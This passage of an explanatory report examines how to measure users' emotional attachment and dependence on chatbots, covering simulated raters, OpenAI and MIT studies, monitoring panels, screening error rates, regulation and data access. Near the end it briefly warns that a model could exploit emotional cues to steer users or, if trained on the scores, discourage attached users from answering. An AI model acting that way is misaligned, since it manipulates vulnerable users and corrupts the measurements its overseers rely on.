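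Training simulators on real conversations helps. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds of thousands of real user messages, with a rule that it confides more only when the chatbot has earned it. Only 2.28 percent of the real messages showed deep disclosure in response to good support, so they had to add artificial examples of these moments, which matter most in companionship. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings tracked real users' ratings better than those of simulators given only instructions. The 909 conversations in that test concerned maths tutoring and writing documents, where a user's satisfaction depends largely on whether the help worked.

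A developer could also give real transcripts to a language model and have it fill in the scale. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* reports a test in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated all 838 conversations with the paper's agreeable and challenging chatbots. For all three models, the ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed by between 4.5 and 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 and 1.6 in two studies with human readers.

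Standard deviations are smaller among the models, but this doesn't show that they are better raters, partly because each set of ratings came from one model and not from hundreds of people with different standards. The models also exaggerated the chatbot's excitement. On those items, human readers rated the flattering version about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale, while the models rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. The models may have classified the chatbot as a flatterer and raised its scores on everything. Each model rated each conversation only once, and nobody tested how well the models agreed with one another on individual conversations. The paper also names different model versions in its methods and its discussion, which makes the test harder to repeat. The result does support using models to tell an obvious flatterer from an obvious critic by behaviour visible in the text.

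Transcripts don't directly show whether a user felt someone was present, and models do worse when they have to infer a feeling. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the transcripts of 25 older adults' conversations with a robot. The models rated each conversation from the robot's side, with items such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me", and the researchers compared these ratings with the participants' own. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment. For whether talking to the robot had felt comfortable or strange, they ranged from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had reported less comfort.

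A scoring error on a reverse-worded item could produce the same pattern, and this is worth checking because the item was perfectly reversed in a set of invented conversations. Such an error would not easily explain a small live trial in which four people rated the strangeness of talking to a robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model running the robot rated it at 1.25. The models gave nearly the same answers each time. Two of them also agreed closely on Godspeed's anthropomorphism index (a correlation of 0.84), but the older adults had never filled in Godspeed, so it is unknown whether the models were right.

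Choosing a better human comparison group doesn't remove the difficulty. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that models came close to trained experts in judging empathy in conversations. On six of nine aspects, however, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had sought support. A model that closely matches experts may therefore still misjudge how the people seeking support experienced the conversation.

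The most ambitious substitute is to have models simulate the respondents too. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete 68 questionnaire items about work. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but their answers were too uniform, and they produced significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. The best model did no better than a simple statistical method that used no language model. Overly consistent answers also inflate alpha, so a developer who tested a presence scale on simulated respondents would probably overestimate its reliability. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) is more favourable. It concludes from four studies that simulated answers can help at an early stage to identify which items belong together,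 but not to validate a scale for individuals. Neither work covers chatbot scales. A team could reasonably use simulated respondents to discard clumsy items before a pilot, but not to estimate how present a new version feels to users.

### When users also benefit

A higher presence score isn't necessarily bad. Someone who feels listened to may find it easier to keep to a plan or get through a difficult week, and a company could reasonably accept more presence for benefits like these. The score doesn't show whether users benefited, so the study has to measure that too.

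Li and colleagues' exercise study shows why ratings are a poor substitute for measuring a chatbot's benefit. Thirteen people used three versions of a WhatsApp coach that ran on the same model with the same coaching plan but differed in empathy. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the least empathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet with the more empathetic versions, their step counts rose more on average and their intention to follow the advice grew faster. With 13 people, the difference in steps could easily be chance. The design is still worth copying because it keeps the useful content constant, varies the social manner and measures something the users wanted.

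If the warmer version of Ruth's chatbot helps people no more than the cooler one, the extra presence brings a risk of attachment without any added benefit. If it helps more, the company has to weigh that benefit against the risk, and the other scores matter. The extra presence is easier to defend if users' beliefs about what the chatbot wants stay the same than if more users think it wants to keep them talking.

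Companionship can be a benefit in itself, as it is with a novel or a radio programme, even if it improves nothing else. A study can therefore ask people whether they valued the time. But people can value something they are losing control of, so their enjoyment shouldn't cancel out evidence that they have tried and failed to cut down. The company should write down beforehand which benefit, and how much of it, would justify exceeding the margin, so that an enthusiastic team can't choose a justification after seeing the results.

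A new version can also help users on average while seriously harming a few. If it led one user in 200 to lose control of their chatbot use, a group of 260 would include no such person about 27 percent of the time. Even if the group included one, nobody could tell from a single case whether the new version was responsible.

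## Monitoring users after release

Among a million users, a harm that affects one in 200 would reach 5,000 people, so monitoring can detect what a pre-release comparison misses. But nobody assigned these users to the chatbot at random, so if their scores rise, the cause may be the chatbot, events in their lives or a change in who uses the product.

### Whom to ask, and how often

The company should draw a random sample of everyone who has used the chatbot recently and question the same people repeatedly. It should also invite people when they sign up, because someone first questioned after a year of nightly chats has no earlier score for comparison. People who stop using the chatbot should stay in the panel, because although some lost interest, others may have left after several failed attempts to cut down.

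A random sample contains few heavy users, so the company should invite them at a higher rate and then give their answers less weight in the overall average. If the heaviest tenth of users make up half the sample, each of their answers should count one-ninth as much as anyone else's. The company also needs a fresh sample for each survey, since people who answer the same questions repeatedly may start to notice their habits and change them.

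*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users turn to general-purpose chatbots for social and emotional support within a few days, while unhealthy attachments can develop gradually. A reasonable schedule would be to survey users at sign-up, after two weeks, after four weeks and then every three months, with extra rounds before and after each major update.

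The users the company most needs to hear from may be the least likely to answer its survey. Suppose a tenth of users are heavy users, and those who reply average 4 on a seven-point attachment scale, while other users average 2. The company invites 10,000 users at random, and 40 percent of ordinary users reply but only 20 percent of heavy users do. The raw average is 2.11, and weighting heavy users to a tenth of the sample gives 2.20. But if the heavy users who didn't reply would have averaged 5, the true average is 4.8 for heavy users and 2.28 overall. Weighting can't detect this difference, because it assumes that heavy users who reply resemble those who don't. The company should therefore pick some non-respondents at random and try harder to reach them, with a payment, a phone call or a two-question version of the survey.

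### Six items and the records to compare them with

A monitoring questionnaire has to be short, but it needs at least three items for each construct. The items below cover the past two weeks. Nobody has tested this set, so it would need the same interviews and trials as any other new scale.

| Item | Construct | Usage record that might support it |
|---|---|---|
| When I was upset, I turned to the chatbot for comfort | Attachment | Conversations in which the user asks for comfort |
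| Knowing I could talk to the chatbot helped me face something difficult | Attachment | None |
| I would miss this chatbot even if a similar one replaced it | Attachment | Requests to restore an old version |
| I tried to use the chatbot less and failed | Dependence | Overriding a time limit the user had set |
| I lost sleep because I was using the chatbot | Dependence | Long sessions in the middle of the night |
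| I neglected people, work or study because I was using the chatbot | Dependence | None |

The company should report the two constructs separately and also ask users what they mainly use the chatbot for. Usage records can only supplement these answers, since a nurse on night shifts may have long sessions at three in the morning without losing sleep.

Linking users' answers to their usage records requires consent. The company should ask separately for permission to use the answers, to link them to counts such as minutes and session times, and to link them to automated labels of what the person wrote. Users should be able to refuse any of these without penalty and to withdraw later. The analysts need only a study number, the answers and the summary figures. A separate team can hold the key that connects study numbers to accounts and delete it on a date fixed in advance. Some people will answer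 the questions but refuse the link, and comparing their answers with everyone else's shows whether the linked group is unusual.

### What OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found

The best-known attempt to combine these sources began in 2024 at OpenAI, which had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, according to The New York Times. The team surveyed users, applied automated classifiers to their conversations and ran a four-week trial.

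*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two parts. The researchers studied people who talked aloud to ChatGPT in its Advanced Voice Mode. They compared "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. In November 2024 they offered both groups 11 questions in a pop-up, and 4,076 people answered, including 1,743 power users. Three questions were about whether users would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT, if its voice changed or if its "personality" changed. Power users were slightly more likely to expect distress at such changes and to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group called it a friend.

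The survey pop-up appeared only on the website, but Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones. People who used ChatGPT only by voice on a phone never saw the survey, and they could include some of the most attached users.

For the second part, a language model answered questions about conversations, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The 25 classifiers produced about 36 million labels for more than 3 million conversations, and no human read the text. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most triggered most classifiers in under 1 percent of their conversations, but for a few people the share passed 50 percent, which an average over all users would have hidden.

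The labels need as much scrutiny as questionnaire items. The classifier for distress at the chatbot's unavailability counts frustration during downtime or when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose, so a programmer swearing at a crash could be counted alongside someone who misses a companion. Long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, as it was in the analysis of the trial. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of messages would wrongly flag about 5 percent of five-message conversations and 39 percent of fifty-message ones. When Phang and colleagues recalculated the trial results to allow for length, the overall pattern held, but the heaviest users stood out less.

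The analysis joining the survey to the labels covered only about 400 people, because it required a completed survey and mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This is useful evidence that the survey answers and the labels partly measure the same thing, though the group was small and unusual.

Phang and colleagues also fitted a trend line for each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. The team could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives had caused the rise. Usage data can be misleading about causes, as a comparison of voice and text shows. On the platform, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice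 or text, the classifiers did not fire clearly more often for voice users. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished. Participants in each of the three modes (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked for at least five minutes a day.

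| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items, scored 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Contact with family and friends | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items, scored 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" items of the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for a chatbot, scored from 1 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, scored from 1 | 1.20 |

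The craving items cover distress at separation and needing the chatbot, so they are closer to measuring attachment than strict dependence. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes loss of control, which brings it closer to dependence. Both show a floor effect, with average scores close to the minimum.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, with less human contact and higher scores for dependence and problematic use. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with about 0.1 points more emotional dependence. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of time, and people with less human contact at the start tended to use the chatbot more. Voice users scored lower on dependence than text users who spent the same amount of time, but voice also led people to spend more time (6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice,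 compared with 4.35 with text), so comparing users with equal time partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and the rules excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, so the results leave out anyone who gave up on the chatbot.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent longer socialising, and the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed. Participants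 knew which group they were in, so some may have answered as they thought they should. Still, 84.4 percent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so a company that monitors only its users' emotional conversations could overlook an effect on their social lives.

### When the users or the model change

A chatbot's users and their requests change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1 percent.

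Such changes can reverse a trend. Suppose a fifth of users want company from the chatbot and average 4.0 on attachment, while the rest average 1.5, so the overall average is 2.0. A year later the two groups' averages have risen to 4.2 and 1.6, but an influx of office workers has halved the share who want company, so the overall average has fallen to 1.86. Recalculating with the original mix of users gives 2.12. The company should publish both figures, because the product itself may have changed the mix. If a friendlier version leads people who used the chatbot for spreadsheets to want company from it, the recalculated average would leave out that important change.

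A new model is harder to deal with because it can change both users' bond with the chatbot and how they interpret the questions. It is best to give panel members the new model at randomly assigned times over several weeks and survey everyone throughout. If scores change only among those who have the new version, the update caused the change. A dozen interviews in each group can help show whether people feel differently or interpret the questions differently. Phang and colleagues hold that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so the company should explain the staggered release when it recruits the panel.

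### Why most flagged users would not be dependent

If the company wants to use a questionnaire to find individual users who are dependent on its chatbot, it needs a cut-off score, which the dependence scales now in use lack. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 users are dependent, and a scale with a good cut-off identifies 80 percent of those 1,000 people and correctly clears 95 percent of the other 99,000.

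It flags 5,750 people, of whom 800 (14 percent) are dependent, and misses another 200 dependent users. A message telling everyone flagged that they have a problem would be wrong for 4,950 of them. A neutral offer, such as a tool for setting time limits, does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

Giving the flagged group a second questionnaire would help. If it were as accurate as the first, 640 dependent users and about 250 others would remain flagged. This assumes that the two questionnaires' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, since someone who misreads one questionnaire about chatbots will probably misread the next.

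The company might only want to know how common dependence is. The flagged share, 5.75 percent, is far too high, but it can correct the figure if it knows the scale's error rates:

true share = (flagged share + share correctly cleared − 1) / (share correctly caught + share correctly cleared − 1)

This gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or exactly 1 percent. Small changes in the 0.95 figure change the result a lot, as the table shows for a true rate of 1 percent.

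| Share the scale really clears | Share of users it flags | Estimate if the company assumes 95% | Estimate if the company assumes 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.75% | 1.0% | −0.34% |
| 94% | 6.74% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

An error of one percentage point in the scale's false-positive rate would either more than double the estimate or make it negative, which is impossible. Errors of that size are normal. If the company tested the scale on 500 people whom clinicians had found not to be dependent, sampling error alone would leave the false-positive rate uncertain by about two points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.2 points would take more than 45,000 people.

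Tracking the flagged share over time avoids some of this, because a constant error largely cancels out. But if an update changes how people read one item, and the scale then correctly clears 94 percent of non-dependent users instead of 95, the flagged share rises by about one percentage point even though no one has become dependent.

The same arithmetic applies to automated classifiers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. In ChatGPT's user base, 0.15 percent is more than a million people. Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has verified OpenAI's prevalence figures. If 0.15 percent is the raw share of users flagged, the system must wrongly flag fewer than about one user in 670, because false alarms are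 included in that share. If OpenAI corrected the raw share, the estimate depends on error rates that the post does not give. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition combines a bond with harm, so it would miss a user who is harmed but never mentions it in a chat.

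Most of what OpenAI has since published about emotional reliance concerns its models' replies, not its users. The same post reports that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 97 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o on such conversations found 42 percent fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the post's mental health topics. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, and cautions in the later GPT-5.6 card that error rates on its hardest test conversations don't represent ordinary traffic. These tests measure whether a model discourages unhealthy reliance when a user expresses it, but not whether fewer users are becoming reliant.

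### A personality update as a test of the scores

When a company changes a chatbot's personality, researchers can check whether attachment scores predict how users react. If they do, people with high scores should be more distressed by the change than people with low ones.

Boles reports that Julian De Freitas and his colleagues studied two such changes through 54,861 Reddit posts. Replika abruptly removed erotic role play in February 2023, and OpenAI switched from GPT-4o to the reportedly cooler GPT-5 in August 2025 after announcing the change. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika communities and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT ones. About 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed the loss of a bond, and about 15 percent of such ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health,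 with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures are shares of posts, so a distraught user who posts thirty times is counted thirty times, and an unpopular update may also attract people who had never posted before. The larger rise for Replika may mean that companion users are more attached, but Replika's change was also more sudden and removed a whole feature. The main limitation is that nobody had measured the posters' attachment beforehand, so the study shows that updates distress some users but not that a questionnaire could have identified them.

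A company with a monitoring panel could find out by taking the last scores from before it announced the update, then asking about sleep, mood and daily functioning a week and a month afterwards. The follow-up should ask about more than whether people miss the old version, since that question nearly repeats an attachment item. The company should also account for how lonely or low people already were. A programmer whose workflow broke may be furious without feeling any loss, so attachment scores should predict sadness better than they predict complaints about features.

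The scores should also predict distress better than hours of use do. Otherwise, the questionnaire adds nothing to the usage logs. OpenAI already had some of the necessary data. In November 2024, nine months before it changed its chatbot's "personality", it had asked users whether such a change would upset them. Reusing those answers would need the users' agreement. Companies should not make distressing changes for research, but they can study changes they already plan to make and keep the old version available for a time.

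### What the law requires

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional dependence. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, and identified emotional dependency as one of the risks. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the measures' aims include the healthy development of these services and the protection of individuals' rights.

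The December 2025 draft covered AI products that think and communicate like humans and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this phrase could mean only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use but named no questionnaire or cut-off score. Agencies often revise drafts, so providers should rely on the final Chinese text for their duties, starting with Article 10. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* lists that article as a design requirement. If the rules require a provider to assess dependence but prescribe no instrument, the provider will have to choose one, and the screening example shows how many users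 it could wrongly label.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is narrower. As signed in October 2025, it covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law again doesn't name an instrument. It also doesn't require them to measure attachment or dependence.

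### Who may use the scores

A record of who is lonely, attached or unable to stop using a chatbot is sensitive even if half of it is wrong. Hackers could steal it, an insurer might want to buy it, and a court could order the company to hand it over. The Carnegie Mellon researchers already study chatbot conversations that became public through lawsuits. People who know software is scoring their messages for loneliness may confide less, which would harm those who benefit from confiding and distort the scores.

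The company's own incentives are a more immediate problem. Phang and colleagues warn that models or their makers may exploit emotional cues to shape what users do, and a company would learn from a monitoring panel which cues work. If a product team with a retention target learned that attached users cancel less often, it could, without any malicious intent, pick the version that raises attachment, offer a discount just when a user tries to leave, or train the next model on the scores.

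Restricting access to the answers matters more than a written rule against these uses. The safety team should hold the individual answers, and the product team should see only group results, with no way to look up an account. Nobody should train a model to raise or lower the scores. A model trained to lower them could learn to do it by discouraging attached users from answering.

Well-meant uses carry risks too. Fang and colleagues suggest that, as a person's use grows, a chatbot could become more emotionally distant and encourage them to see other people. In the screening example, most of the people it became distant from would not be dependent. Some of those who were attached might experience the change as losing someone, as the Replika users did. It would be better to tell users about the pattern and let them decide whether the chatbot should change.

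A company also has reasons to want low scores, and it controls the wording, sample and date of the survey. Outside researchers could check its results, but they have difficulty obtaining private conversations. The OpenAI trial partly solved this problem. Its participants agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the data to MIT. For routine monitoring, an outside body could draw the sample, hold the key to the study numbers and publish the results whether or not the company likes them.
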